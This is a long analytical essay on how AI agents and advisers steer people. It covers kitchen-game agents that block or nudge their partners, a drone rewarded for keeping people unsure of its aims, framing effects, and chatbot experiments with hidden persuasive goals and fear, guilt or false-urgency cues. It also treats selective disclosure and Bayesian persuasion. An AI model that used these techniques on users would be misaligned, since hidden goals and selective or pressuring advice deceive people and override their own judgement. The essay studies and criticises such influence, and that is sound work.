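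For their first experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games of 1,200 moves each under the normal scoring, in which every soup is worth the same. In five more games, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters, without the other player knowing. They then rescored the recordings with bonuses that none of the players had been playing for. In one kitchen, a soup now counted double if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in another, if it contained only tomatoes.

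The agent learned by estimating how much reward tends to follow each action in each situation. Suppose a person picks up a nearby plate and delivers a soup worth 20 points ten moves later. The agent discounts future reward by 1% per move, so it values picking up the plate at 20 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 18 points. If people usually pick up plates that are close to them, having a plate beside the partner is worth nearly as much, and so is putting one there. One recording might show a player changing their mind and leaving a plate on the counter, and another might show a player picking up a plate that happened to be close. Training can combine the two into a plan that no one in the recordings carried out. Training also penalised high estimates for actions that were missing from the recordings, because the agent had no live partner whose responses could correct an overestimate.

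In one of the test games, the agent puts a plate on the counter near its partner and leaves to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The partner, who is carrying an onion, drops it, takes the plate and serves the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that nobody in the recordings had influenced a partner this way, although the recordings did contain the separate parts of the behaviour.

The agent learned to block in a second experiment. The kitchens in this one were more open, players could get in each other's way, and a soup made only of tomatoes counted double. Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games in each kitchen. They told the player in the agent's position about the bonus, and told the other player that they were missing some information. This encouraged the informed players to try to influence their partners, so these recordings, unlike the earlier ones, probably contain deliberate steering.

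For this experiment, the agent also learned to condense the last four game states into eight numbers that helped it predict its partner's next move. It could then stand in front of the onions only while its partner seemed to be heading for them, and return to its own work once the partner turned to the tomatoes.

The same ten people tested the agents in both experiments, playing 30 games of 400 moves for each kitchen and training method. In the first experiment, the agents trained by offline reinforcement learning scored higher than agents that imitated the recordings. In the second, the agent that tracked its partner's strategy scored highest.

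To check whether the best agent scored higher with people only because it was a better cook, Hong and colleagues paired the agents from the second experiment with a scripted partner that always made the poorer choice, such as fetching onions, whatever the agent did. All the agents then scored about the same, so the best agent's lead depended on having a partner who could respond to it, not on better solo cooking. The test doesn't entirely rule out that the agent led because it was good at predicting people's changing behavior and adapting to it, since that skill would also be useless with a partner who never changes.

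Hong and colleagues also note that people paired with the agent earned much more in the last 100 moves than in the first 100, which they take to show that the partners had changed their behaviour. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because a pair can't score until they have fetched three ingredients and waited for them to cook. The agent probably did steer people, as the example games suggest, but these figures don't measure how much.

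### Would one sentence have done the same work?

It is unclear whether the ten test partners knew about the double reward. Hong and colleagues report what they told the players in the recordings, but not what they told the people who later played with the agents. They describe the problem as helping people who lack information or play poorly, which suggests the partners didn't know. But the same ten people played in both experiments, and one kitchen in the first also had a tomato bonus, so some may have found out.

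If the partners didn't know that tomato soup scores double, telling them would have taken a second or two and let them judge whether the tomatoes were too far away. They could also have used the information in any other kitchen with the same rules. Blocking them took up the agent's time as well as theirs, and it didn't tell them why tomatoes were better. If they did know and went for the onions out of carelessness, telling them would have added less, though a reminder could still have helped.

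Nobody could speak in this game, so the experiment can't show whether talking would have worked better than steering through actions. HERB's partners changed course more often when the robot gave commands than when it only moved, so there is some reason to expect that talking would have worked here too. One could find out what Hong and colleagues' partners had learned by asking them afterwards which soup was worth more, or by letting them play with a new partner that never blocked anything. Those who had worked out the scoring would probably still choose the tomatoes.

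Telling the partner "Soups count double when you deliver them" would have explained the bonus, but she would still have had to spend time fetching a plate. The agent would have helped most by saying this and passing her the plate as well. She would then have already known why she should serve the soup, and the plate would have been a convenience.

### Robots that have to keep influencing people

Steering gets harder when people meet the same robot again and again. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, set out to make a robot's influence last, and they began by defining influence formally. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. The robot starts with a policy π⁰ and the person has a baseline policy of their own. A new robot policy π′ is influential if it meets two conditions:

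- the robot's expected total reward is higher under π′ than under π⁰;
- the person follows a different policy from their baseline when they interact with π′.

Sagheb and colleagues' model also gives the person a reward, but this definition does not use it. A robot that leaves someone worse off can therefore count as influential, as long as the robot gains and the person's behaviour changes. The definition also ignores how the change comes about, so a robot can meet it by explaining the situation, blocking the way or frightening people into moving. A robot that helps someone choose better but slightly reduces its own reward does not meet it. The definition is meant to separate useful influence from incidental changes in behaviour, and it does that well enough. But an engineer who trains a robot to satisfy it has no reason yet to expect the robot's influence to be respectful, or even helpful.

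In Sagheb and colleagues' driving studies, the simulated autonomous car and the participant had nearly opposite goals. The car earned reward for slowing down the participant's car, while the participant earned points for getting further along the road, staying on it and not crashing. When the car got a participant to yield, the participant usually made less progress and so earned fewer points.

The studies began with a car that used an existing method, which treats each encounter as a separate game in which the car moves first and the driver then makes the best available response. Forty-five people took part online, choosing from a menu whether to yield or pass, and ten drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals. Each met the car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. At first the car often got people to yield. By the end, online participants passed it significantly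 more often and in-person drivers got significantly further along the road. The exception was the online roundabout, where people had rarely yielded in the first place. The in-person drivers had practised beforehand until they reliably reached expert-level scores, so they are unlikely to have simply become better drivers.

As a defender of steering might hope, these people watched what the car did, tried passing it, saw their points go up and changed their minds about yielding. The car lost its influence because they had learned how it behaved.

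Sagheb and colleagues responded with a model in which the robot plans for changes over time in how people react to it. They tested a simplified version on a drone. Eleven participants walked back and forth across a room, fetching blocks to build a tower, while the drone flew across their path. A drone using the older method gave way whenever the person came within a fixed distance. The new one earned extra reward for keeping people uncertain about its objective, and in practice it switched at random between crossing boldly and giving way early. Each person met each drone 25 times. The new drone spent significantly less time backing up, which was the researchers' measure of how often people let it go first.

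In the last study, 20 people drove with three cars: a new one that used a nearly exact version of the model, the older one, and one whose movements included random noise. They met each car 30 times on the highway and 30 times at the intersection. Drivers found ways around the older car and the noisy one, but the new car kept slowing them down. At the intersection, the new car was also involved in fewer collisions than the others.

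The drone raises the most serious worry about respect. Jiang and colleagues rewarded robots for behavior that people could learn to predict, while Sagheb and colleagues rewarded the drone for leaving people unsure of its aims. It is sensible to yield to a drone you can't predict, so the drone didn't entirely bypass its partners' reasoning. But it acted partly to keep them from learning something that would have helped them decide. An influencer that does this treats people's ability to learn as an obstacle, even if nobody ends up worse off.

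Drivers in the last study noticed some of what was happening. On seven-point scales, they rated the new car as harder to predict than the other two and agreed more strongly that they had changed their driving because of it. Sagheb and colleagues didn't ask whether the drivers had realised that the car was trying to slow them down, or whether they minded. You can notice that you brake more around a certain car without suspecting that it is designed to make you do so. People may well resent steering once they recognise it. HERB's pilot participants lost trust in a robot that never gave in, but this is weak evidence of such resentment, because stubbornness annoys people even when they know what it is for.

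### Whether nudges bypass reasoning

Philosophers have had much the same argument about nudges. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch hold that nudges can disrespect people even though they leave every option open. They see "something paternalistic, not merely beneficent" in policies that exploit people's psychological foibles to benefit those same people (quoted in Collins 2018, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). Their main reason is that a nudge may threaten a person's control over her deliberation and her ability to assess her alternatives for herself (quoted in Gingerich 2015, *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*).

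They conclude that a government which treats its citizens as agents should be reluctant to influence them except by rational persuasion. According to socialscience.international's profile *Daniel Hausman*, they also suggest that citizens may find openly coercive policies easier to monitor than nudges. The argument is weaker for a kitchen partner, who has none of a government's power, but a company whose AI works alongside millions of people is closer to the case they had in mind.

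Hausman and Welch's concern with control over deliberation applies to some kinds of steering much more than others. A player who sees the tomato soup score double keeps full control of her deliberation and has more to deliberate about. Blocking limits her options more than a nudge would, but she can see it and think clearly about it. The plate is harder to recognize as an attempt to influence her. A habit of avoiding onions comes closest to what Hausman and Welch fear, because it can keep an alternative from ever occurring to her.

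Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, adds that nudges are meant to correct flawed deliberation but use the same mental mechanisms that caused the flaws. He also asks what standard the nudger uses to judge a choice flawed. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, appeal to what a person would prefer after correcting for mistakes, but Hausman objects that behavioural economists have found no stable ranking of preferences beneath those mistakes. Hong and colleagues' agent avoided this difficulty only because the researchers had set the score. They warn that an agent that is wrong about what people value could push them to do "better" at the wrong thing.

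*Salvaging the concept of nudge* (Saghai, 2013) defends nudges on the grounds that people can easily resist them. In a reply to commentators, Saghai (2013) accepts that nudges "work primarily by activating shallow cognitive processes", but argues that they can still leave a person in control, as long as she can easily resist them and neither the influence nor her circumstances seriously interfere with her doing so. This test concerns whether she could resist, so it doesn't require her to have actually thought about the choice.

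In an open kitchen, the player seems able to resist both the plate and the blocking. She can leave the plate where it is, and she can walk around the AI, though that takes more effort. In a narrow corridor, she can't get around it. The player who dropped her onion to pick up the plate could easily have held on to it. A high success rate doesn't show that an influence is hard to resist, because people also go along with influences they don't want to resist.

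De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a person can resist a nudge without knowing about it. A player who is determined to make onion soup will walk past the plate whether or not she realises that the AI put it there to influence her. But this protects a player less if she hasn't made up her mind, because she may pick up the plate without considering an alternative, even though she could easily resist.

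Another defence is that nudges don't have to bypass reasoning. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Neil Levy describes "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to genuine evidence and change their behaviour by changing their beliefs. One of his examples is choosing a source the audience will listen to, so that they don't reject good evidence because of who presents it. In the kitchen, the AI might deliver its tomato soup when the player is looking at the scoreboard. The AI calculates the timing, but it draws her attention to something true and relevant. Critics reply that such a nudge still takes advantage of how her attention works. That seems a mild complaint when she would otherwise miss the evidence, and a speaker who waits until someone is listening also takes advantage of attention.

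A bolder version of this defence is that even ordinary nudges count as reasons, because people take them as implicit recommendations. If a cafeteria puts the salad at the front, customers may reasonably assume that someone thinks it is a good choice, and it is rational to follow a recommendation from someone who knows more. The plate fits this description fairly well, because when a teammate puts a plate beside you and walks off to fetch onions, you can usually tell that they want you to serve the soup.

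At best, this defence shows that leaving the plate is as good as a recommendation given without reasons. The player who takes it is still relying on the AI's judgement without knowing why she should be the one to serve. If she thinks the AI left the plate there by accident, she takes it only because it is close, not because she is following a recommendation. The defence also doesn't cover a habit that continues after its cause is gone, since nobody is recommending anything by then.

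Lichtenberg (2016) points out in *For Your Own Good* that a cafeteria manager has to put the food in some order, and any order will affect what people eat, so she can't avoid influencing them by refusing to nudge. Likewise, the AI has to put its plates somewhere, and it would be odd to demand that it put them where they are least useful. But it is reasonable to ask that it choose their positions for reasons it could openly give the player, such as her being closer to the serving hatch.

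### When an action is better evidence than words

Economists use the phrase "cheap talk" for statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener can't check. If the AI says that tomatoes are worth the walk, the player has to decide whether to believe it, because an AI that was mistaken or wanted the onions for itself could say the same thing. But if the AI walks past the onions next to it and spends ten seconds fetching tomatoes from the far side of the kitchen, it gives up time it could have used to make soup. The player then has better evidence that it really rates tomatoes more highly.

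The strength of this evidence depends on what the AI loses. Unlike a person, who gives up an hour of their life by spending it on something, a robot gives up something only if the time matters to its goal. If its real goal is to keep the player away from the onion counter, it may lose nothing by taking a long walk. The player would have to know the robot's goals to read the signal correctly, and the uncertainty-seeking drone was built to keep people from knowing its goals.

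An action can also fail to convey its reason even when it sets back whoever takes it. HERB lost time whenever it resisted its partner, and an observer might have inferred from this that the direction was important. But nobody could tell from the resistance that HERB's sensor needed to face the door.

Demonstrations avoid much of this difficulty because they don't depend on the AI's motives. A player who doesn't trust the AI at all could still learn the scoring by seeing the score jump after a tomato soup. Not having to take the AI's word is an advantage when the AI can't easily take responsibility for what it says.

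Even blocking might teach someone something in this way. If the player gives up on the onions, makes a tomato soup and sees the double score, she has a good reason to keep making tomato soup, not just a new habit. Hong and colleagues say that agents could act as implicit coaches for people who lack knowledge, and this is how it might happen. But the blocking would only have made her try the tomatoes, and she would have got her reason from the scoreboard. Without it, she would have been diverted from the onions with no reason to prefer tomatoes. The AI could also have shown her the score by making the soup itself, without getting in her way.

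People who learn from outcomes also need to see more than one outcome. If the AI keeps a player from the onions, so that she only makes tomato soup, she can't compare it with onion soup and may think all soups score as well. An AI that controls which outcomes she sees can also mislead her without saying anything false. For example, it could deliver tomato soup only when she is watching and never let her see how long the soup takes.

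Learning this way can also be slow, and the learner can be worse off in the meantime. The drivers who learned to pass Sagheb and colleagues' first car met it a dozen times in each setting, and they fell behind every time they yielded while learning. A short cooking game may end before the player has made enough soups to notice a pattern. When a single mistake can be serious, as with the dose of a medicine, a person needs the warning before the first attempt, and an AI that can speak should give it in words.

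## How the wording of advice changes choices

An AI that warns someone about a medicine can say that a dose harms 5% of patients or that it leaves 95% unharmed, and people may decide differently depending on which they hear.

Two descriptions frame the same facts differently when they are logically equivalent, meaning that anyone who knows one is true can work out the other without more information. A framing effect occurs when people choose differently depending on which description they get. In the kitchen, "tomato soup scores double" and "every other soup scores half as much as tomato" are two frames for one fact. "We're losing, so hurry up with the tomatoes" isn't another frame for that fact, because it adds a claim about how the game is going.

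Framing poses a difficulty for the view that advice respects people because it gives them something to weigh. If an adviser can change people's choices by wording the same facts differently, some advice seems to influence them by other means.

### The disease problem

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. In it, a country expects a disease to kill 600 people and must choose between two programmes. Programme A is certain to save 200 people. Programme B has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody, so it also saves 200 people on average (1/3 × 600).

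Tversky and Kahneman described the same two programmes to one group in terms of lives saved and to another in terms of deaths. In the deaths version, 400 people will die under programme A, while programme B has a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that 600 will. Most people who read about lives saved chose the certain result, programme A, while most who read about deaths chose the gamble, programme B.

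The effect still appears in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, which includes the problem with a scale from 1 (strongly favour A) to 6 (strongly favour B). The average answer was 2.85 when the wording described lives saved and 3.84 when it described deaths, so people leaned towards A in one case and towards B in the other. A later wave of the survey gave almost the same averages. The averages for the two wordings were only about a point apart, though, so the change in wording shifted people's preferences without determining them.

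An AI adviser could easily produce the same effect. Suppose an illness, untreated, will take six years off a patient's life. Treatment A will certainly save two of those years, and treatment B has a 1/3 chance of saving all six and a 2/3 chance of saving none. The AI could tell her, "I recommend A. You will keep two of the six years for certain," or "I recommend A. You will lose four of the six years for certain." If she responds as most people did to the disease problem, she will accept the recommendation in the first case and ask about B in the second, although the AI has given her the same recommendation and the same information both times.

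### Whether framing bypasses reasoning

One view is that a framing effect must bypass reasoning. Both versions give the patient the same reasons for choosing A, so if she accepts it after one and rejects it after the other, something besides those reasons changed her choice. She would probably be uncomfortable if she saw both versions, and she is unlikely to say, "I chose A because you said 'keep'." An AI that chooses its wording to get a particular answer is relying on something she wouldn't count as a reason.

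In *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, Kong (2025) adopts the working assumption that manipulation works through fast, automatic thinking and rational persuasion through slow, deliberate thinking. People usually respond to a frame quickly and without noticing, so under this assumption framing would count as manipulation.

A quick response to wording can be reasonable. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that two logically equivalent frames can tell a listener different things, because speakers don't choose between them at random. People tend to call a glass half empty if they have watched it drain from full, and half full if they have watched it fill from empty. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably guess that the glass used to be fuller. In the same way, a doctor who says that 90% of patients survive an operation probably thinks that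 90% is a good rate. A patient who doesn't know the normal rate learns something useful from the doctor's choice of words, so it can reasonably affect her decision even though "10% die" would state the same fact.

The disease problem may also be a less pure example of a wording effect than it looks. The psychologist David Mandel has pointed out that people can take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. Read this way, the statements are not equivalent, and the first makes programme A sound better.

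Sher and McKenzie's argument depends on a speaker's wording reflecting what the speaker knows or thinks. With an AI, this connection may be weak. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four language models summarise product reviews and news interviews, and used another model to classify the tone of each text. The tone changed in about 22% of cases, and for product reviews the most common change was from positive to neutral. A shopper reading such a summary could reasonably but wrongly infer that the reviewer was lukewarm. The four models were small or old, and Alessa and colleagues did not test their assumption that a change of tone affects readers. A change of tone can also involve more than framing, because a summary may lose content as well as enthusiasm.

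An AI's advice may also depend on how the user words the question. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) describes a test in which a model is told either the chance that an action will lead to a good outcome or the equivalent chance that it won't, and is then asked, "What should I do?" If the model's advice changes with the wording, a user who asks nervously may get a cautious answer and take it as independent confirmation that she was right to worry.

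Sher and McKenzie defend the listener's reasoning, but whether the speaker respects that reasoning depends on what the speaker does. Suppose an AI says "you will keep two years" because its developers found that this wording gets more patients to agree. The patient takes the wording as a sign that two years is a good result. Her inference is reasonable, but the AI has given her a false clue, like the man in Grice's example who leaves someone else's handkerchief near a murder scene. So if frames carry information, choosing one purely for its effect looks worse, because it exploits the patient's reasoning as well as her habits.

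### Frames in conversations with an AI

In an experiment by Pilli and Nallur (2026), reported in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, a chatbot gave people a version of the disease problem, varying the wording without recommending either option. Beforehand, some people had answered easy yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others had compared a series of performers by fees, ratings and number of shows and tried to remember the details. Each performer was described in terms of earlier ones.

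After the demanding conversation, the wording had a large effect, equivalent to 32% of people choosing an option under one wording and 68% under the other. After the easy conversation, the equivalent figures were 45% and 55%, a difference that could have been chance. Giving the distance to a restaurant in miles or in minutes made no reliable difference after either conversation. In a third problem, a message about the environment made people more willing to take public transport, again mainly after the demanding conversation. But that message added a consideration, so it wasn't strictly framing.

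This finding fits the view that framing bypasses reasoning, since people seem to have relied more on the wording when they had less attention. It is also consistent with Sher and McKenzie's view, because a tired listener might sensibly rely more on hints from the speaker. Either way, an adviser that has just tired someone out should be more careful about its wording. Pilli and Nallur found that language models could reproduce the pattern, including the stronger effect after a demanding conversation. They hope this will help designers step in when users are likely to choose badly, but a company could use the same predictions to decide when to make its offer.

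Advice can also be worded positively or negatively. In *The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames* (2025), students repeatedly chose between a green card and a blue card, with advice from a computer program that was right 60% of the time. Its message might be that green would bring a reward, or that blue would bring a loss. One card won and the other lost, so both messages were advice to choose green, but students relied more on the positive ones. The two experiments had only 38 and 74 participants, and the adviser was not presented as an AI.

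Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, varied how they described an AI adviser and kept its advice the same. They asked 175 students to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. The AI suggested an answer for every sample and was always wrong about one type. With its help, students misclassified 13% of the difficult samples if they had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 20% if they had read that 80% were correct, and 29% if they had read neither.

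Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors protects people more than emphasising accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the difference between the two wordings wasn't statistically significant. The only reliable difference was between students who had read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong and students who had read nothing about accuracy, and only in the second half of the assisted task. The experiment therefore gives better support for telling people the error rate than for any particular way of wording it.

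### What an adviser can do about frames

Every statement has some frame, so an adviser can't avoid framing by speaking neutrally. But it can give both the survival and death figures, as in "Of 100 patients like you, 90 survive the operation and 10 die." One number still has to come first, but the patient doesn't have to work out the other herself.

An AI can also give absolute numbers. *Digital health tools and point solutions*, a guide to judging such products, gives the example of an app that lowers patients' average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, from 8.0% to 7.8%, while a competitor's app lowers it from 8.0% to 7.9%. The first app's seller can truthfully advertise a 100% greater improvement, because a fall of 0.2 points is twice a fall of 0.1. Anyone who has the absolute figures can calculate the relative one, but nobody can tell from "100% greater" that the apps differ by a tenth of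 a point. Giving only the relative figure therefore omits information as well as framing it.

Numbers are less helpful when the framing comes from the choice of noun. In *Effects of Patient Portal Message Framing on Treatment Preferences and Expectations*, American adults read messages about the same scan of a torn meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. People were more likely to want invasive treatment if the message described damage than if it used neutral wording or called the tear degenerative. "Damage" suggests something that needs mending. An AI would probably do better to explain how well people with such tears manage without surgery than to search for a word without associations.

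These remedies make advice longer, and Pilli and Nallur's results suggest that wording may more easily sway people who are already working hard. For a simple decision, a single sensible frame may be better than a paragraph. The adviser can still choose that frame for a reason it could openly give, such as matching the survival rates in the patient's leaflet. One way to check whether an AI is using a frame to steer is to ask whether it would switch to the opposite wording if that made people more likely to agree.

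### Pressure is different from framing

Some wording influences people by frightening, shaming or hurrying them. "You must decide tonight" is false urgency if the offer is open until Friday. "Think what this will do to your children" appeals to guilt. Such sentences add a claim, often a false one, or a demand, whereas framing describes the same facts in different ways. The remedies for framing don't help here, because an invented deadline has no honest counterpart for an adviser to present alongside it.

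Wording can arouse strong feelings without being manipulative. If a dose can kill, a clear warning will be frightening, and the fear is justified. Akbulut and colleagues count an appeal to fear as manipulative when it exaggerates a real danger or makes one up.

Advice that mentions other people can also inform or pressure. An accurate report of what similar job seekers did gives a job seeker some evidence about what works, whereas "everyone will think you're lazy" only gives her a reason to fear other people's opinions. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) compared three ways of presenting a recommendation, such as to look in other sectors: as plain advice, with a justification based on what similar job seekers did, or with a warning about biases that can affect a job search. All three had very similar effects, a reminder that changing the wording of advice often makes little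 difference.

### Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues tested the effect of such pressure from a chatbot. Each of their 10,101 participants considered a question about public policy, finance or health. The questions included whether the police should use live facial recognition, how to divide an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and which of two fictitious supplements to take for better sleep. Participants marked their position on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and marked their position again. They could then act on their view, for example by signing a petition or staking a small bonus on their investment strategy.

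About a third of the participants learned about the topic by talking to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as turning them against the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues. Another third talked to the same model with a hidden goal but no instructions to use the cues, and with orders not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The remaining third turned over information cards as the control. The cards also favoured one side, so the experiments compare a persuasive chatbot with slanted reading material. They don't show how either compares with balanced information.

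Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning an out-group
- making people doubt their surroundings, such as the news media
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

An AI judge looked for manipulative cues in the conversations about public policy. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of responses from the model given only a hidden goal. Appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt were the most common. In separate conversations with simulated users, the corresponding rates were 64.5% and 22.3%, but only 1.9% when the model's task was to help the user reach a decision. Giving the model a side to argue for seems to have been enough to make it put some pressure on people.

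These rates are rough. The judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples, but on a set of difficult cases it matched ordinary people's labels only 57% of the time.

The table shows how often people switched to the side that the cards or the chatbot favoured, among those who started on the other side.

| | Information cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
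| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and finance, both chatbots changed significantly more minds than the cards did, but they didn't differ significantly from each other, even though the chatbot told to manipulate used pressure more than three times as often on policy. On health, the chatbot told to manipulate changed more minds than the cards or the other chatbot. The chatbot with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards on health, and it did worse than them among people who already leaned toward the view it favored. Of those people, 50% became much firmer in their view, compared with 58% of those who read cards.

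The chatbots also affected what people did, though less strongly. About 40% of those who had talked to either chatbot about a policy were willing to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who had read cards. About 60% of those who had discussed investments with a chatbot staked some of their bonus, compared with 52% of those who had read cards. On health, neither chatbot had a clear effect on what people did.

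Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards were unusually persuasive because they were written as reviews by other users. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health than about the other subjects.

People were less likely to come around to the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on their surroundings. This doesn't prove that frightening people backfires, because the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. The resistance would then explain both the appeal to fear and the failure to persuade.

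### Why changed minds don't measure respect

Advice that changes fewer minds is not necessarily more respectful. The health chatbot with only a hidden goal changed no more minds than the cards did, but it still hid its aim from the people it was talking to. Similarly, a chatbot that invents a deadline is no more respectful when the user checks the date and takes her time.

People also change their minds for good reasons. When Greubel and colleagues' chatbot promoted the better of two funds, anyone who understood why that fund was strictly better should have switched to it. Akbulut and colleagues think their chatbots may have done so well on finance partly because a conversation let people go further into the technical details than cards did. The percentages don't distinguish people who came to understand the investments better from people who gave in to pressure.

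Asking people how the AI treated them also doesn't settle whether it respected their autonomy. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. On finance, the average was 3.8 both for the chatbot with only a hidden goal and for the one with instructions to manipulate.

The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That may be a sensible limit for a law, since regulators need something they can prove, but a clumsy attempt to frighten someone can fall outside the ban and still be disrespectful. Counting cues comes closer to measuring respect because it is based on what the AI said, but it doesn't show why the AI said it. More than nine in ten responses from the policy chatbot with only a hidden goal contained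 none of the eight cues, and those responses served the hidden goal too.

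## How true advice can steer by what it leaves out

An AI can steer someone by choosing which facts to mention, without lying to her or frightening her. Suppose tomato soup in a cooking game scores twice as much as onion soup but takes much longer to cook. To get the player to fetch tomatoes, the AI can tell her about the score and leave out the cooking time. Everything it tells her is true and relevant, and she can weigh it for herself, but she has only the evidence that favours tomatoes.

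Selective disclosure means saying only true things, but choosing which ones to say to produce a certain decision. It is a harder problem than lying for those who think that advice respects reasoning. They can exclude lies by limiting their claim to advice that gives honest reasons, but an adviser who discloses selectively also gives true reasons, and they may be good ones.

### Omissions, lies and short answers

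A liar asserts something she believes to be false, as the AI would if it said "Both soups cook equally fast." A speaker can also mislead with a true statement. If the player asks whether tomato soup takes long and the AI answers "The last one was ready in time," she will conclude that it doesn't, even if the last one was ready with only a second to spare. In both cases the AI misleads her by what it says about the cooking time, whereas with selective disclosure the cooking time never comes up.

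The line between omitting a fact and implying something false is blurred, because someone who lists an option's advantages as if giving the full picture suggests that it has no serious drawbacks. But a listener can check a lie or follow up an evasive answer with a more precise question, whereas with an omission she has nothing to check and may not realise there is anything to ask about.

Some omissions are harmless, since any short answer leaves out nearly everything the speaker knows, and a player with ten seconds left doesn't want a comparison of cooking times. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) doesn't count it as manipulation when a speaker who is short of time gives only the strongest points, or skips one to avoid a distraction. That excuse weakens as a conversation gets longer and the speaker still doesn't mention what is missing. It also doesn't excuse a speaker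 who puts the fact in the small print so that nobody will notice it.

A speaker can say exactly the same sentence whether they left something out harmlessly or to steer the listener, so the difference has to lie in why they left it out. One test is to reverse the omitted fact and see whether the AI still leaves it out. If the AI mentions cooking times in kitchens where tomatoes cook faster, but never in kitchens where they cook slower, it isn't omitting them for brevity.

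### Steering a perfectly rational listener

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that an adviser who controls the evidence can steer even someone who reasons perfectly and knows what the adviser is doing. Its main example is a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant, but the same numbers work for an AI that advises someone on whether to adopt a new method at work.

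Suppose the new method has a 0.3 probability of being better than her current one. She wants to choose correctly, so she will adopt it only if that probability is at least 0.5. The AI wants her to adopt it whether or not it is better. The AI can choose how to test the method, but it must tell her which test it chose and report the result truthfully.

The AI chooses a lenient test that a better method always passes and a worse one passes in 3/7 of cases. It recommends any method that passes. The chance that the method is better and passes is 0.3 × 1, or 0.3, and the chance that it is worse and passes is 0.7 × 3/7, also 0.3. The AI therefore recommends adoption 60% of the time and is right in half of those cases. The person knows all this, so when she hears a recommendation she puts the chance that the method is better at 0.5, which is just enough for her to adopt it.

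Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a listener who is exactly undecided does what the adviser wants, but a slightly stricter test would give her a positive reason to comply. If the test were much more lenient, so that half of the worse methods passed, a recommended method would be better only 46% of the time, so she would ignore the recommendation.

The table compares this with other ways of advising her.

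| What the AI does | How often she adopts | How often she chooses correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no advice | 0% | 70% |
| Discloses fully whether the method is better | 30% | 100% |
| Recommends every better method and 3/7 of worse ones | 60% | 70% |
| Recommends every method, and she believes it | 100% | 30% |

With the lenient test, the AI gets twice as many adoptions as it would with full disclosure, but the person is right exactly as often as she would have been with no advice.

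It works because the AI loses nothing when a method fails the test. She then knows for certain that the method is worse, but she would have rejected it anyway. Making her certain in those cases allows a pass to raise her estimate of the chance that the method is better to 50%, just enough for her to adopt it. Her beliefs are still correct on average, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 equals the 0.3 she started with. The AI gains only because she must either adopt the method or reject it. If she could use the new method for a share of her work equal to the chance that it is better, she would use it for 30% of her work on average, whatever the test.

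A listener who doesn't know the rule is worse off. She may think the AI recommends only better methods. Under the lenient test she then makes the same choices as the listener who knows the rule, but she feels certain the recommended method is better when she should give it even odds, and she may throw out her old equipment or skip a second opinion. She also lacks the protection of knowing the rule, so the AI no longer has to stop at 3/7 and can use a test that every method passes. The AI can still truthfully say "It passed my test", but she now chooses correctly only 30% of the time.

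The listener who knows the rule has reasoned faultlessly from true information. The AI has not bypassed her judgement, but it has used it for its own ends by controlling what information she had. So advice can engage someone's reasoning fully without respecting it. The philosopher Moti Gorin similarly holds that even sound arguments can manipulate. Saying that she knows what the AI is doing and is no worse off for it is a poor defence, because she consulted the AI to find out which method is better and it could have run a test to tell her. The same defence may excuse a prosecutor, whom everyone expects to take a side.

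### When silence gives the adviser away

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the AI chose a test that left it partly ignorant too, so it doesn't hide any result. An AI agent that decides which searches to run or which data to analyse is often in that position. But an adviser may already have all the facts and only decide which to reveal. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that such an adviser gains nothing by withholding facts if the listener can check what it reveals.

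Suppose the AI knows how good a method is on a scale from 1 to 5, with every rating equally likely, and can either prove the rating or say nothing. It wants the listener to think as well of the method as possible. If she took silence to mean an average rating of 3, the AI would prove every 4 and 5. Knowing this, she would infer from silence that the rating is 3 or lower, which averages 2. The AI would then do better by revealing a 3. Silence would now mean 1 or 2, so the AI would do better by revealing a 2 as well. In the end, the AI stays silent only when the rating is 1, so the listener can always work out the rating. Economists call this unravelling.

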